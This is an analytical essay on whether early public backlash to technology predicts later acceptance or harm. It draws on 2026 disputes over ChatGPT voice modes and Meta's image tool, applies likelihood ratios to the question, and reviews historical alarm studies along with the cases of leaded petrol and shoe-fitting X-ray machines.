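# Does early user backlash to a new technology predict later acceptance or harm?

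## What a backlash could predict, and how to test it

When a company changes a widely used product, some users often protest, and the company has to choose between withdrawing the change, altering it, and waiting for the anger to pass. This kind of protest is usually called a backlash, meaning visible, organised or widespread objection to a technology or product change soon after people encounter it. How much weight a backlash deserves depends on what it predicts, and people who argue about this often have different predictions in mind. Some mean that users will, or won't, come to accept the change, while others mean that it will hurt somebody.

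In a current case, OpenAI announced on 10 November 2026 that it would retire two older modes for talking aloud to its chatbot ChatGPT, Standard and Advanced voice, on 11 December in favour of a newer one, GPT-Live. According to OpenAI, voice use has nearly doubled since GPT-Live came out, and nearly everyone who uses voice already uses the new mode (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*). TechRadar's *I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me* describes the objectors as a "small but vocal" group. Their petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), asks OpenAI to keep Standard voice alongside GPT-Live, arguing that customers depend on the older mode for work, education and accessibility.

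OpenAI has faced this protest before. In August 2025 it announced that it would retire Standard voice in thirty days, and users complained. On 9 September it relented, saying that the mode was "special to many" and would stay while the company worked on their feedback. Users copied the statement into the forum thread *Please don't retire standard voice*. The first protest delayed the retirement by about fifteen months.

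Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave way faster. In July 2026 it launched a feature that let people generate images from public Instagram accounts, and dropped it within days. Critics, including a Hollywood union, had objected on privacy grounds (The Straits Times, *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash*, 2026). Meta conceded that the feature had "missed the mark" (Miller, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*, 2026). Such retreats are common enough that three weeks later Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, described them as a pattern.

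### Acceptance is one thing and harm is another

Here, acceptance means continued use or stated approval after the first reaction. Harm means damage to users or other people that can be shown with evidence other than the complaint itself. Otherwise, every backlash would count as proof of its own claims. A technology can be accepted or rejected, and in either case it can be harmful or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes.

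| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | People keep using it and nobody is worse off. | People keep using it while it damages them or someone else. |
| **Rejected** | People give up something that would have done no damage. | People give it up, and the damage stops or never grows large. |

Whether people got used to a technology is a separate question from whether it harmed them. Facebook's users protested against the News Feed in 2006 and then kept using it, which is good evidence of acceptance but very little evidence about harm. The same is true of OpenAI's usage figure. If nearly all voice users have moved to GPT-Live, most of them will probably put up with the retirement. But the petition's claim about accessibility concerns a minority who may be unable to move, and the usage figure doesn't show whether that claim is true.

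One possible mistake is a false alarm, a backlash or warning about a harm that later evidence shows to be absent or negligible. Another is a silent harm, a real harm that users did not protest against when the technology was new. People who think protest is mostly noise remember the false alarms, while people who think companies ignore their users remember the warnings that came true. Because silent harms drew no early protest, hardly anyone remembers them as failures of protest to predict harm.

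Philosophers of technology have made a similar distinction for decades, mostly about power plants and waste sites. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, uses "social acceptance" to mean that a community accepts a technology "or merely tolerates" it, and "ethical acceptability" for a judgement that takes the moral issues into account, including issues other than harm, such as fair procedure. Taebi lists six ways in which acceptance can mislead. People may have poor information, the wrong public may have consented, or the burdens may fall on other places or later generations. The reasons for accepting may also be bad, the procedure may be unfair, or the risks may cross borders.

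One of Taebi's cases, which comes from earlier work by Wigley and Shrader-Frechette, has two of these faults. A company in Louisiana asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and communities did so. The company never told them that the plant would enrich uranium, and it never gave them a numerical estimate of the risk. It also consulted communities farther away instead of the people living closest to the proposed sites. Their acceptance was almost no evidence that the plant was safe, because the people who gave it did not know what they were accepting and would not have borne the worst of any harm.

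Users who dislike an app can delete it, but that doesn't protect bystanders, the people a technology affects even though they don't use it. In Meta's case, the owners of the public accounts had the most to lose. Someone who enjoyed making the pictures could have given the feature five stars, but that rating wouldn't have shown what the owners thought.

Protest still matters. Taebi criticizes decisionmakers for treating opposition as an obstacle and asking how to secure acceptance instead of why people object. Sometimes people object because planners overlooked something, such as a community that bears the risk while a whole region benefits. Taebi also cites the philosopher Sabine Roeser's argument that the emotions of people exposed to a risk can offer insight into it. These are reasons to read complaints, but not yet to think that complaints and harm occur together often enough for one to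 predict the other.

### How far a backlash should move the estimate

Medicine has a standard way of asking how much a signal is worth. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, defines the likelihood ratio of a test result as the probability of that result in a patient who has the disease, divided by its probability in a person who doesn't. Put harm in the place of the disease and a backlash in the place of the positive test:

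**likelihood ratio = P(backlash | harm) / P(backlash | no harm)**

The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is the share of harmful changes that draw a backlash, and the bottom is the share of harmless changes that draw one. A ratio of 3 means that harmful changes draw a backlash three times as often as harmless ones.

The ratio alone can't say how likely harm is. For that one also needs the base rate, which is how common harm is among comparable changes before anything is known of the one at hand. The clinicians' guide gives the example of a common form of glaucoma, which about 2.5% of people over 40 in south India have. Anyone of that age who walks into a general eye clinic there starts with a 2.5% chance of having it, before the doctor has looked at anything. Bayes' theorem then joins the two numbers:

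**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. "Prior" means before the signal and "posterior" means after it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of product changes do harm, and that 60% of the harmful changes and 30% of the harmless ones provoke a backlash. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2. A backlash therefore doubles the odds of harm from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 18% (2/11).

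Silence is a signal too, and the same rule covers it. Users stay quiet about 40% of the harmful changes and 70% of the harmless ones, which gives a ratio of 40/70, or about 0.57. The chance of harm falls from 10% to about 6%. It is easier to see why with a thousand invented changes laid out:

| | Backlash | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 270 | 630 | 900 |
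| **Total** | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

A manager who dismisses every backlash in this table will be right 270 times out of 330, but will ignore the backlash against 60 of the 100 changes that did harm. A manager who acts on every backlash, and takes no other action, will still miss the other 40 harmful changes.

A likelihood ratio of 2 is weak by medical standards. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a study of laboratory tests for a grapevine disease, repeats a common scale on which ratios from 2 to 5 produce small but sometimes important changes in probability, and only ratios above 10 produce large and often conclusive ones. If the base rate of harm is 10%, a backlash would need a ratio above 9 to make harm more likely than not.

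The base rate matters at least as much. With a ratio of 2, a backlash raises a 2% chance of harm, as one might assume for a new colour scheme, to about 4%. It raises a 40% chance, for a product that resembles several known to have done damage, to 57%. Two people can agree about how informative protest is and still disagree about what to do, because they started with different estimates of the chance of harm. Doctors have the same problem, and *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* is about the controversy over where the starting estimate should come from.

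A small shift in the chance of harm can still change a decision. Suppose withdrawing a product would prevent all the harm. Withdrawal is then worthwhile on average if the harm would be more than 1/*p* times as bad as the withdrawal, where *p* is the chance of harm. At 10%, the harm would have to be more than ten times as bad. After a backlash, when the chance is 18%, the threshold falls to 5.5 times, and after silence it rises to nearly 17 times. An 18% chance is therefore enough to justify withdrawing a feature that might ruin people, but not one that might only annoy them.

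Predicting acceptance requires a separate calculation, which divides how often a backlash precedes lasting rejection by how often it precedes acceptance. There is no reason to expect this ratio to match the one for harm. A backlash might not help predict whether people will abandon a technology but still be a fair guide to whether it will harm them, or the reverse.

### What a real test would need

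To replace the invented numbers with real ones, someone would have to collect a set of product changes without selecting them by outcome, record which ones drew a backlash, and then look for harm using evidence other than the complaints. The set has to include changes that drew no backlash, because a list of famous protests can show how many of them proved right but can't fill in the right-hand column of the table.

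The count also depends on what qualifies as a backlash. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the protest that followed when OpenAI replaced an older ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Thousands of people posted within hours, and OpenAI restored the old model within days. It retired the model from every ChatGPT plan after 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from X under the protest's hashtag, which came from 381 accounts. The size of this backlash depends on whether one counts posts, people or the share of all users. If a single angry thread were enough, nearly every change to a popular product would qualify, harmful or not, and the ratio would fall towards 1. A ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis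 of tuberculous meningitis*.

Lai's findings also suggest why harmless changes might draw protest fairly often. Some of the posts were about lost work routines and more were about a lost companion, but Lai argues that the removal of choice turned these private grievances into a collective protest. The evidence is an association between kinds of wording in the posts, so it can't establish the cause. Still, if the argument is even roughly right, a forced switch can set off a backlash whether the replacement is worse, better or the same, which raises the denominator of the fraction.

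Companies sometimes withdraw a change before its long-term effects are known. Nobody will find out what a year of Meta's image feature would have done to the people in the pictures. Counting the case as a harm averted assumes that the feature would have caused harm, which is the question being tested. If it is counted as a false alarm instead, the protest is treated as mistaken only because it succeeded. Leaving such cases out could also bias the test, since they may well be the ones where the complaint was most convincing.

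I would also be slow to carry a ratio from one product to another, even a well-measured one.

*Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of a test for a brain disorder, describes likelihood ratios as largely independent of how common the disease is, so doctors can use them in different clinics. Protest is less consistent than a laboratory test because it depends on how many users a product has, whether they have a forum to meet in, and probably whether the company has given way before. Users who won a reprieve for Standard voice in 2025 had good reason to protest again in 2026, whatever the merits of the new mode.

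### Why staged releases make the question pressing

Staged deployment means releasing a system to successively larger groups of users, with a decision before each expansion. The European Union's code for developers of general-purpose AI includes a version of it. In the code's example, cited by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer first gives registered users access through a programming interface, then widens access after successful monitoring. Developers who sign the code must also judge whether the serious risks are acceptable before they proceed (ALLAI, 2025). According to the European Commission, these safety provisions apply only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

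User reaction is tempting evidence at such a decision because it is early, plentiful and easy to collect. The GPT-4o protest formed within hours and was free to read. Evidence of harm may take months to gather, and some harms take longer than that to occur, but the decision about the next group of users may be due in a week. By then the developer can usually tell whether the first group has, in Taebi's words, "accepted—or merely tolerated" the system. Bystanders are harder to hear from at this stage than at any later one, because when only a few thousand people have a new image tool, the people whose photographs they feed into it may not know it exists.

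## How often past public alarms about technology were right

The large collections of past cases include only controversial technologies, so they cannot provide a likelihood ratio, which also requires counts from uncontroversial ones. They can still show how often public alarms about technology were right. In one collection, 58% were. Another team found only four false alarms among 88 cases, though about a third of the 88 were still undecided. The results differ because the teams chose their cases differently and used different standards for calling an alarm false.

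### Mazur's 31 health alarms

Edward Lawless's *Technology and Social Shock* (1977) examines 45 cases of public alarm over technology. Lawless's team chose them from more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had worried part of the public. A typical case study covered the background, the events that raised the alarm, the main actors and the outcome. Many of the scientific disputes were still open, so Lawless could not say who had been right.

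A generation later, *True Warnings and False Alarms* (Mazur, 2004) scored warnings about the health risks of technology from 1948 to 1971. Mazur, a sociologist and engineer, took Lawless's cases and dropped those with no serious bearing on human health, such as a corn blight and a dispute over whether an antique statue was authentic. That left 31 warnings, including those about thalidomide, asbestos, oral contraceptives, X-ray machines used to fit shoes, a nuclear test in Alaska and injuries on synthetic turf.

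Mazur asked whether each warning had identified a real hazard, using what scientists knew 30 to 50 years later. Whether the warning had been sensible at the time was a separate question. The verdicts generally follow the recent positions of authoritative bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Mazur didn't count a case as undecided just because some experts dissented, since a long enough search will find an expert to defend almost any of the warnings.

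In the early 1950s, citizens' groups in Wisconsin protested against adding fluoride to drinking water, arguing that it was a rat poison. *Looking Back at Fluoridation* (Mazur, 2001) relies mainly on a 1993 review by a National Research Council subcommittee to assess the health risks. The subcommittee examined more than 50 epidemiological studies and found no credible evidence that fluoride in drinking water causes cancer, though it accepted that fluoride mottles some people's teeth. A much-publicized study linking fluoridation to cancer deaths had not adjusted properly for age, and cities with older populations have more cancer anyway. Mazur still thinks health officials were reckless to promote fluoridation so early, with so little data on people, so the protesters could be wrong about cancer but still right that nobody had checked carefully enough.

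Mazur deferred to regulators when the evidence was inconclusive. Half a century after the first warnings about X-rays, nobody knew whether very low doses do any harm, but regulators agreed almost unanimously that people should avoid needless exposure. Mazur took this as society's judgement and counted the warning as valid. This is a weakness of the method, because an alarm that persuades regulators can count as correct even if nobody has shown any harm.

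In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book for *Resources*, the journalist J.W. Anderson reports that 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) were valid and 13 were not. The 31 aren't a random sample of alarms, but even if they were, a sample that small would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 41% to 74%.

### What set the valid alarms apart

Mazur looked for features that a person could have noticed when an alarm first appeared. The clearest was whether the news came from a scientific source, which Mazur defined as trained scientists at a recognized research institution who had reported their work in the usual way, normally after peer review. The warnings about shoe-shop X-ray machines rested on widely accepted evidence that high doses of radiation cause cancer, whereas the first warnings about fluoridation came from politically active laypeople.

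Warnings were also less likely to be valid when the news was already full of other health threats. The history of fluoridation suggests why. Opposition to it peaked in the early 1950s and again in 1964, when fear of communism and socialized medicine was high, and once more around 1970, as the environmental movement rose. Mazur compares the opposition to a surfer catching a wave. If wider fears can set off alarms whether or not a technology is dangerous, more harmless technologies will draw alarms, and each alarm will be weaker evidence of danger.

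According to Resources, warnings that journalists or their sources had worked to publicize were as likely to be valid as warnings that got routine treatment, and the amount of coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was true. News coverage isn't the same as the number of people complaining, but the result is a reason for caution about judging a backlash by how loud it is.

Scientists' warnings proved true more than twice as often as warnings that came from government officials or citizen advocates. To turn this into a likelihood ratio, one also needs to know how many warnings of each kind there were. Suppose, for illustration, that 16 of the 31 came from scientists and 15 from everyone else. For the scientists to be right more than twice as often, at least 13 of their 16 warnings must have been valid:

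| Illustrative split | Valid | Not valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientific source** | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| **Other source** | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | 18 | 13 | 31 |

**likelihood ratio = (13/18) / (3/13) = 72% / 23% ≈ 3.1**

Only the totals of 18 valid and 13 false alarms come from Mazur. The split by source is an assumption, and the likelihood ratio depends on it. With 10 scientific warnings the ratio would be at least 6.5, and with 21 it could be as low as 1.8. With a ratio of about 3, a scientific source would raise the chance that an alarm was valid from 58% to 81%, while an alarm from officials or citizens would still have a 33% chance of being valid.

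Rachel Carson's warning about the insecticide DDT fits neither rule. She had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her book *Silent Spring* appeared in 1962, soon after alarms over contaminated cranberries and thalidomide. An editor who judged alarms only by their source and isolation would have given less weight to the book that did most to launch the modern environmental movement.

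### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) tested a complaint about the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that governments should act against a suspected hazard before the evidence is conclusive. Critics say that this leads governments to regulate risks that don't exist. The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples of such mistakes, and collected 88.

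In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner list all 88 cases with a verdict on each. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They looked for evidence first from international panels such as the World Health Organization, then from national bodies, and used individual journal articles only when neither had reviewed the question.

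| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, without its waste |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

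Of the four false positives, saccharin is the most familiar kind. It caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 the United States required a warning label, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism doesn't apply to people. Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill pests and bacteria, met resistance for longer. American regulators allowed it for wheat and potatoes in 1963, withdrew permission for canned bacon in 1968 after animal studies found ill effects, and approved nothing new for many years. A World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe in 1981, but shoppers stayed reluctant, and many people regard their resistance as the main reason the technique never spread. This is a fairly clear case of people rejecting a technology that was harmless, at least to those who ate the food. Hansen and Tickner would not call it harmless to the workers who run the equipment.

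The other two false positives were alarms about diseases rather than technologies. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease, to destroy much of the harvest, but the damage never came. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million people were vaccinated before the government suspended the programme. The epidemic never came, but by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. It struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million of the unvaccinated. One member of the government's advisory committee had been wary of injecting nearly 200 million people and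 had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the danger was clearer, a concern that proved sound.

### Cox's objection

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thought the sorting was biased. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he praises the idea of testing the precautionary principle against history, but argues that the team labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he says they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as established causes. For dioxin, he says, they took an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risk was real. Cox says people using criteria like these can classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might be why the team found so few false positives.

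Hansen and Tickner, citing a 2007 reply by their team, concede that the sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might count differently. They argue that their criteria are open enough for others to repeat the exercise, and that with so many cases the main finding should hold even if some were reclassified.

Cox has the stronger argument about the 28 real risks. The standard for "real" was low. Acid rain met it because it had damaged certain sensitive forests, chiefly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, even though scientists had found no such damage in most forest ecosystems. Calling an alarm "false" required near-agreement among scientists that there was no harm, which is hard to get on any subject. But reclassifying the doubtful "real" cases would mostly make them "uncertain". It would not produce more proven false alarms, and Cox does not claim to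 have found any. It is reasonable to conclude that the 88 cases include at least four false positives and an unknown number of others that nobody can yet identify.

The two collections overlap, which allows a rough check on how much the verdicts depend on who makes them. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven of the alleged false alarms on their list to Mazur, and they classify none of the seven as a regulatory false positive. They consider mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG real risks, and the 1959 cranberry scare undecided. They classify chemical mace and laundry detergents as alarms that led to no regulation, another detergent ingredient as a trade-off between risks, and pollution from taconite mining as a case where critics looked too narrowly. If all seven are among Mazur's 13 mistaken warnings, reclassifying only the two that Hansen and Tickner consider real risks would raise the share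 of valid alarms from 58% to 65%.

Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because the studies asked different questions. Mazur judged whether each warning was right and avoided leaving cases undecided. Hansen and Tickner asked whether a government had made a mistake, so they couldn't count a false warning as a mistake if no government had acted on it.

### Why four in 88 is not a false-alarm rate

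The count of 4 false alarms in 88 cases includes only those in which a regulator overreacted, so it doesn't show that fewer than 5% of alarms about technology are false. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism was an influential false alarm by almost any ordinary standard, but it was left out because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link. A series of large studies then found no association, and in 2004 ten of the original authors withdrew their support for the findings. Meanwhile, vaccination rates in Britain had fallen. The supposed link between coffee and cancer of the pancreas was left out of the count for the same reason.

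This rule greatly affects the total. Eleven cases are classed as alarms that led to no regulation, a category based on what governments did, so it doesn't show whether the alarms were right. If all eleven were false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks among the cases with a clear verdict, and the share of false alarms would be 35%. The true share is probably lower, since some of the eleven may have been partly justified, but 5% is useless as a guide to public protest when the definition can change the result this much.

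The 88 cases are also a skewed sample. Critics of regulation had put them forward as overreactions, so they should include more false alarms than a fair selection would. If one accepts the criteria, the 28 real risks among them are good evidence that people who complain of needless scares are often wrong. They are weak evidence about alarms that nobody called needless. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with cases where authorities ignored a warning, but a list of accusations against regulators isn't enough to show how common either mistake is.

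### What the quiet cases would add

Mazur's 31 cases leave out technologies that drew no alarm, so they give the share of alarms that were right but not the shares of harmful and harmless technologies that drew alarm, which are both needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. A review in the magazine *Choice*, quoted by Mazur's publisher, noted the gap: "No comparable study exists" of warnings that were neither heeded nor hyped and later proved true.

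The missing numbers could change the lesson completely. Here are two invented worlds that would both produce exactly Mazur's totals:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful technologies | 36 | 180 |
| Harmful ones that drew an alarm | 18 (50%) | 18 (10%) |
| Harmless technologies | 1,300 | 130 |
| Harmless ones that drew an alarm | 13 (1%) | 13 (10%) |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 50 | 1 |

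In World A an alarm is excellent evidence of harm. In World B it is worthless, and 162 harms go by without any.

If 58% of alarms were valid, the odds that a technology was hazardous, given an alarm, were 18 to 13, or about 1.4. Dividing this by the odds before the alarm gives the likelihood ratio, a rough estimate of how many times more likely a hazardous technology was to cause alarm than a safe one. The ratio is about 12 if 10% of comparable technologies were hazardous, and about 3 if 30% were. Alarms would have carried no information only if 58% of all comparable technologies were hazardous, which is hard to believe. So alarms that became national news in those years probably did carry some information, provided that Lawless's cases fairly represent them.

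These cases may not represent public alarms as a whole. Lawless's team meant them to be representative but followed no strict rule in picking 45 from more than 200. The team considered only episodes that had reached the popular press, and it left out most workplace hazards. People choosing cases for a book also tend to pick those with a story, which favors hazards like asbestos over scares that faded within two weeks. If only 30% of all alarms were valid, the ratio at a 10% base rate would fall from 12 to a little under 4.

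Some harms drew no early alarm. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, recalls several from an American childhood. In the 1940s, customers and shop assistants used X-ray machines to check how children's shoes fit. In 1944, doctors used X-rays to shrink Mazur's infected tonsils. Thousands of children received this treatment, which researchers found decades later to cause thyroid cancer. In the decades after the 1940s, trucks and aircraft sprayed DDT over neighbourhoods, and Mazur writes that "most of us didn't care then".

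People could have known in the 1920s that radiation was dangerous. Between 1917 and 1924, about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with radium, shaping their brushes with their tongues, and by 1931 eighteen of them were dead. The pathologist Harrison Martland had been publishing warnings since 1925 that minute amounts could kill. Employers changed the practice, but doctors kept using X-rays for complaints as minor as acne because they and their patients saw this as ordinary medicine.

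The 31 alarms include shoe-shop X-rays and DDT because people eventually objected to them, though their first users had welcomed both. It is fair to count these cases as successful public warnings, but early backlash did not predict the harm.

### When the alarm changes the product

An alarm can also lead to changes in a product that make it hard to test whether the alarm was right. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect bacon and ham from the bacterium that causes botulism, can react with other substances in the body to form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. Critics later called the resulting concern one of the great unfounded health scares, but the warning had changed how bacon was made. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add compounds that block the reaction, and within a year of the start of monitoring nearly all bacon was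 free of measurable nitrosamines. Residual nitrite in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism. A study that found no extra cancer among people eating the new bacon would therefore be very weak evidence that the old bacon had been safe.

Mazur's method handles this better than a simple count of victims would, because it is based on whether the hazard was real. A toxicologist can test a chemical on animals long after sales have stopped. There is usually no comparable test for a withdrawn app feature, such as Meta's image tool, so a count of past product changes would include more cases that nobody can ever score than Mazur's collection did.

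The kind of complaint differs too. Most of the cases in both collections concern damage to the body or the environment, and the alarm often came from scientists or officials with no special attachment to the product. Fluoridation comes closest to a popular revolt, because American communities voted on it and usually said no, but the voters were refusing something new in their water. In neither collection did people object mainly because a company had changed or removed something they relied on, as the petitioners for ChatGPT's Standard voice did.

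## Consumer technologies compared: protest or silence, harm or none

The collections of past alarms contain a verdict on each case but little of its history. Leaded petrol, the shoe-shop X-ray machine, the car in American cities and the microwave oven are four consumer technologies with long records that can supply some of this missing detail. They differ in how early reaction related to later harm. Because they were hand-picked for these contrasts, they show which combinations are possible but not how common each one is.

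### Leaded petrol

Petrol containing tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking, went on sale in the United States on 1 February 1923. Alarm began in October 1924, when men making the concentrated additive at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, went violently insane and several died. A company doctor told reporters he didn't know what the substance was, though he chaired a committee investigating earlier deaths from it. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* recounts that Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told newspapers the same day that it was the additive in a fuel already on sale as "Ethyl". In May 1925 The World, a New York newspaper, reported critics' charge that the manufacturers could have influenced the government's safety tests. The company suspended sales on 5 May, after distributing about 300 million gallons.

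Two weeks later the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought companies, doctors, health officials and trade unions together in Washington. The speeches survive alongside the resulting committee report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926). Henderson put the deaths so far at 11 to 15. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau added up the figures that plant speakers had given that morning and got 149 poisonings.

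Nobody at the conference disputed that the concentrate could kill the people who made it. They disagreed about whether exhaust from the diluted fuel would harm everyone else. Critics predicted a slower kind of injury, because lead builds up in the body. Henderson estimated that if all the lead left the exhaust pipe, a person in a busy street would inhale about half a milligram in ten hours, and a garage worker about 2.5 milligrams. He cited an authority who held that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that putting the additive in all American petrol would spread 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year. Aub didn't know whether that would poison anyone, and wanted proof that it wouldn't before sales resumed.

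The experiments were too poor to settle the matter. Researchers had run exhaust through a test chamber for months and found that the dust in the chamber was 10% lead. This was alarming for garages but was weak evidence about streets. Robert Kehoe, a physician investigating for the company, compared men who had handled leaded petrol with men from Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had ever sold it. He found lead in the excreta of both groups. One critic thought this meant that leaded petrol had already contaminated the whole city. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's school of public health, thought the laboratory had made a mistake. Under either explanation, Kehoe no longer had a valid comparison, and he conceded that his results weren't conclusive.

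The most reassuring evidence was the lack of complaints from people who had been exposed. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health officer, reported interviews with 170 men who had handled the fuel or the additive for an average of eleven months. Most had spilled it on themselves, and 16 of those noticed temporary burning or blotches on the skin. Nine of the 170 had been ill at some point, but none of them blamed the petrol when questioned further. Vaughan considered the results entirely negative for harm, at least for the present.

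Edsall had already explained that such a result was worth very little because only a few people exposed to lead develop the symptoms that doctors recognise, while many more have anaemia, stomach trouble or vague ill health. Henderson doubted that one good doctor in a thousand would recognise slight poisoning from inhaled lead. If they were right, the exposed men would have complained only slightly more if the petrol was harming them than if it wasn't, so their silence was weak evidence that it was safe. I think this is the most useful argument anyone made that day, and it applies to any product whose damage is slow and hard to trace.

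The two sides also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make the world's oil go further, and said it would be wrong to abandon it because of fears. A hospital director who had treated the Bayway men wanted it kept from the public until someone had shown it was safe. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's specialist in industrial disease, asked the chemists to find a substitute. Delegates proposed that a committee of experts report by January, with sales suspended until then.

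The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. But Howell and colleagues warned that they had studied few people for a short time, and that longer experience might reveal chronic disease "of a less obvious character". They insisted that the research continue.

Sales resumed, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, industry funded scientists willing to support it, and fifty years passed before challenges from science, the courts or regulators had any effect. By then many people had forgotten the first dispute, and Rosner and Markowitz observe in their 1985 history, *A 'Gift of God'?*, that most public health experts thought the controversy had begun in the 1970s.

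Researchers could measure the harm to the public once they could compare lead in children's blood with lead in their surroundings. Rosner and Markowitz mention a study that found a high correlation between lead in city soil and elevated lead in the blood of children living there. That correlation doesn't show whether the lead came from petrol or old paint, but independent research eventually became strong enough to support an international phase-out. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) counts leaded petrol among the "widely accepted tragedies". The critics of 1925 were right that leaded petrol was a slow hazard, though they worried chiefly about garage hands, drivers and other workers. Much of the later case against it concerned children, whose mental development lead can damage without making them visibly ill.

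### The shoe-fitting X-ray machine

Shoe shop customers in the 1920s seem to have enjoyed using the shoe-fitting fluoroscope, an X-ray machine that showed them the bones of their own feet. It was a wooden cabinet with an opening near the floor for the feet and an X-ray tube directly below them. Three viewing ports let a child, a parent and the shop assistant look at the same time. *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, a museum history from Oak Ridge Associated Universities, names Jacob Lowe as the machine's most plausible inventor. Lowe, a Boston doctor, showed one to shoe retailers in 1920. By the early 1950s there were about 10,000 machines in the United States, 3,000 in Britain and 1,000 in Canada.

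Shoe-fitting X-ray machines met little early objection. Radiologists reportedly asked a Milwaukee builder to stop selling them because they lowered the dignity of the profession, rather than for safety reasons. This story comes from a 1978 letter about a chance conversation, so it may not be accurate. Advertisers told parents that badly fitting shoes were the danger and that the X-ray would protect their children's feet. *Parents' Magazine* gave one model its seal of commendation.

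In 1946 the American Standards Association limited shoe-fitting fluoroscopes to 2 roentgens, an old unit of X-ray exposure, per five-second look, and children to twelve looks a year. The most common timer setting was 20 seconds, which would give 8 roentgens at the permitted rate. Measurements from the late 1940s showed that the feet received between 7 and 14 roentgens in that time, and that more than 60% of the machines inspected broke the standard. One investigator measured up to 5.8 roentgens a second, enough to deliver 116 in a 20-second fitting. Radiation also leaked as far as ten feet from the cabinet, according to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historian cited in AuntMinnie's *FDA reviews history of 'shoe-fitting fluoroscope'*.

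ORAU knows of no reported injuries to customers from shoe-fitting X-ray machines, but the machines did injure workers. Sales assistants often reached into the beam to squeeze the shoe, and a saleswoman who had used a machine ten to twenty times a day for ten years developed dermatitis of the hands. A shoe model was burned so badly that surgeons had to amputate her leg. It is probably impossible to know whether the machines also gave customers cancer. Cancers caused by X-rays can take decades to appear and look like any others, and shops had no reason to record which children had used the machines.

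The effective objections to shoe-fitting X-ray machines came from people who had measured the radiation or understood its effects. Two articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* described the danger in 1949, and bodies representing surgeons, radiologists and industrial hygienists had issued warnings by the early 1950s. Pennsylvania banned the machines in 1957. By 1970, according to AuntMinnie, 33 states had banned them and the other 17 had restricted them. Historians found no such legislation in Britain or Canada, where some shops used the machines until at least 1970. American shopkeepers may not have minded losing them, since at least one survey found that salesmen considered the machine a gimmick.

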